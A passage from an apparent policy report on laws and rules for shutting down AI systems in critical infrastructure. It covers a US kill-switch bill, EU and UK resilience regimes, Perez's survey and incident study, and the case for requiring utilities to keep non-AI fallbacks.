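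The bill could therefore make the sudden loss of a model more likely without requiring infrastructure operators to prepare for it. The AI company would have to notify users of a shutdown order "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice period. A utility might learn of the shutdown only when its requests start to fail, as could have happened when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026.

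Most pump controllers would probably fall below the bill's cost threshold, so it is more likely to affect control-room assistants built on the largest language models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the bill, the current version would not affect open-weight models, so a utility that runs such a model on its own computers would not lose it through a shutdown order.

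Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Otherwise it will lapse in January 2027, and a member will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve then, because Lieu will join the House leadership and Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

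### Operational resilience in finance

Financial regulators require firms to show that important services can survive disruption. Since 2025, UK firms have had to stay within their impact tolerances under severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires firms to test their resilience, report incidents and control risks from technology suppliers. Shelby notes that both regimes cover AI systems that support these services. The UK Treasury can also designate critical suppliers for direct oversight, and some commentators expect it to designate major AI companies.

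Neither regime requires the fallback to be free of AI. A bank could use a second AI model as its fallback if it can show that its service would stay within the limits.

The table compares the main rules, guidance and proposals.

| Instrument | Status | Who should do what | By when | Non-AI fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary | Operators set thresholds for leaving the AI and keep a way back | No deadline | Recommended |
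| CI Fortify | Voluntary | Operators prepare to run vital systems in isolation | No fixed deadline | Practice in manual operation recommended |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Suppliers of high-risk AI build in a stop; users monitor and suspend | December 2027 for Annex III | Not required |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Covered operators plan for continuity and recovery | Since October 2024 | Not required |
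| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Binding through national law | Identified operators assess risks and take measures | Nine and ten months after notification | Not required |
| NERC EOP-008 | Binding | Grid operators keep and test an independent backup | In force | Backup required, but it may use AI |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Organisations can override or deactivate AI | No deadline | Not required |
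| H.R. 9917 | Proposal | Large AI companies can shut down their systems | Rules due 90 days after enactment | The Secretary must consider backups |
| UK and EU finance rules | Binding | Financial firms keep services running through disruption | In force since 2025 | Not required |

### Perez's survey and incident study

Perez searched forty laws, standards and company policies that govern AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to build in a way to stop it. Just three apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The Korean law lets government agencies request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Under the Vietnamese law, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the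 authorities can also require suspension. Perez found no law, standard or policy that specifies who may approve a return to service, or on what evidence.

The survey probably isn't exhaustive, and it leaves out laws regulating older activities that now use AI. It therefore omits most electricity and water rules, where a utility's duties are most likely to be found. The survey found little about stopping in AI law, but the same can't be assumed of infrastructure law.

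Perez's incident study found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of cases. The study began with 1,400 incidents from the public AI Incident Database. Two language models from different companies classified each incident separately under the same instructions, and Perez removed those in which AI was incidental to the harm. In the 241 incidents where the system was stopped, a company, a public agency or a court usually stopped it. A technical stop built into the system accounted for only 32.

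In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that one was possible but that either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. For physical harm, technology was missing in 51 of 64 cases. That result seems more relevant to pumps and breakers, but 18 of the 51 cases involved chatbots, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. It also comes from an analysis that Perez had not planned in advance.

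The classifications are also uncertain. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on whether and how someone stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez used fixed rules to settle the disagreements. He also checked 24 mostly difficult cases in which the models had agreed, and changed the classifications of five. Treating deepfakes as a legal rather than a technical problem increased the share of cases that lacked legal authority. The database contains few harms that someone prevented quietly, so it can't show how often AI systems in general are stopped in time.

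### Whether the law should require a fallback

Perez proposes two safeguards for when an AI system becomes unavailable or nobody can stop it. The first is a clearly marked manual control on any equipment that an AI agent operates. Anyone present could use it to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. The second is a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services while AI is unavailable. They would have to provide only a minimum set by each sector's rules, such as enough to maintain water supplies. Perez would also delay some irreversible actions by AI agents and keep copies of essential records where the agents cannot reach them.

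The manual control at the pumping station would help against an overflow, but pressing it also stops water from reaching the tank, and a vandal could do this if anyone can press it. The duty to sustain the service would protect the town better. A rule could require the utility to keep at least 700 m³ of water in the tank for 90 days without the AI, and let the utility choose whether to use the programmable logic controller (PLC), manual operation or a combination.

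The main argument for a binding duty is that the public bears much of the loss, and voluntary guidance gives a utility no financial reason to consider that loss. A legal duty would also help a regulated utility justify the cost of spare parts and trained staff to whoever approves its prices.

The argument for leaving the decision to each sector is that services differ greatly, and not only in how quickly staff must respond. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director Nick Andersen said that energy utilities can supply one customer before another when capacity is short, but that water systems aren't designed to do this. UK financial regulators have declined to write AI-specific rules partly because the technology changes within months. Some components don't need a fallback, such as a forecasting tool whose loss would raise costs only slightly.

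A badly written rule could create a false sense of security. The PLC at the pumping station would satisfy a requirement for "a non-AI backup" while still sharing a faulty sensor with the AI. The PLC might also count as AI under the broad US definition that CISA uses and H.R. 9917 refers to. The EU AI Act avoids this problem of definition because its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people.

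These objections are good ones against a law that prescribes equipment, but weaker against a duty to maintain a minimum service. Such a duty would apply only where losing the AI could push the service below the minimum. The law could require the fallback to be independent and regularly tested, as NERC does for control centres, while sector regulators set the service level, the switchover time and how long the fallback must last. A small water utility could comply simply by switching off the AI for a day each year, running the station on its fallback, and sending the regulator the tank readings.
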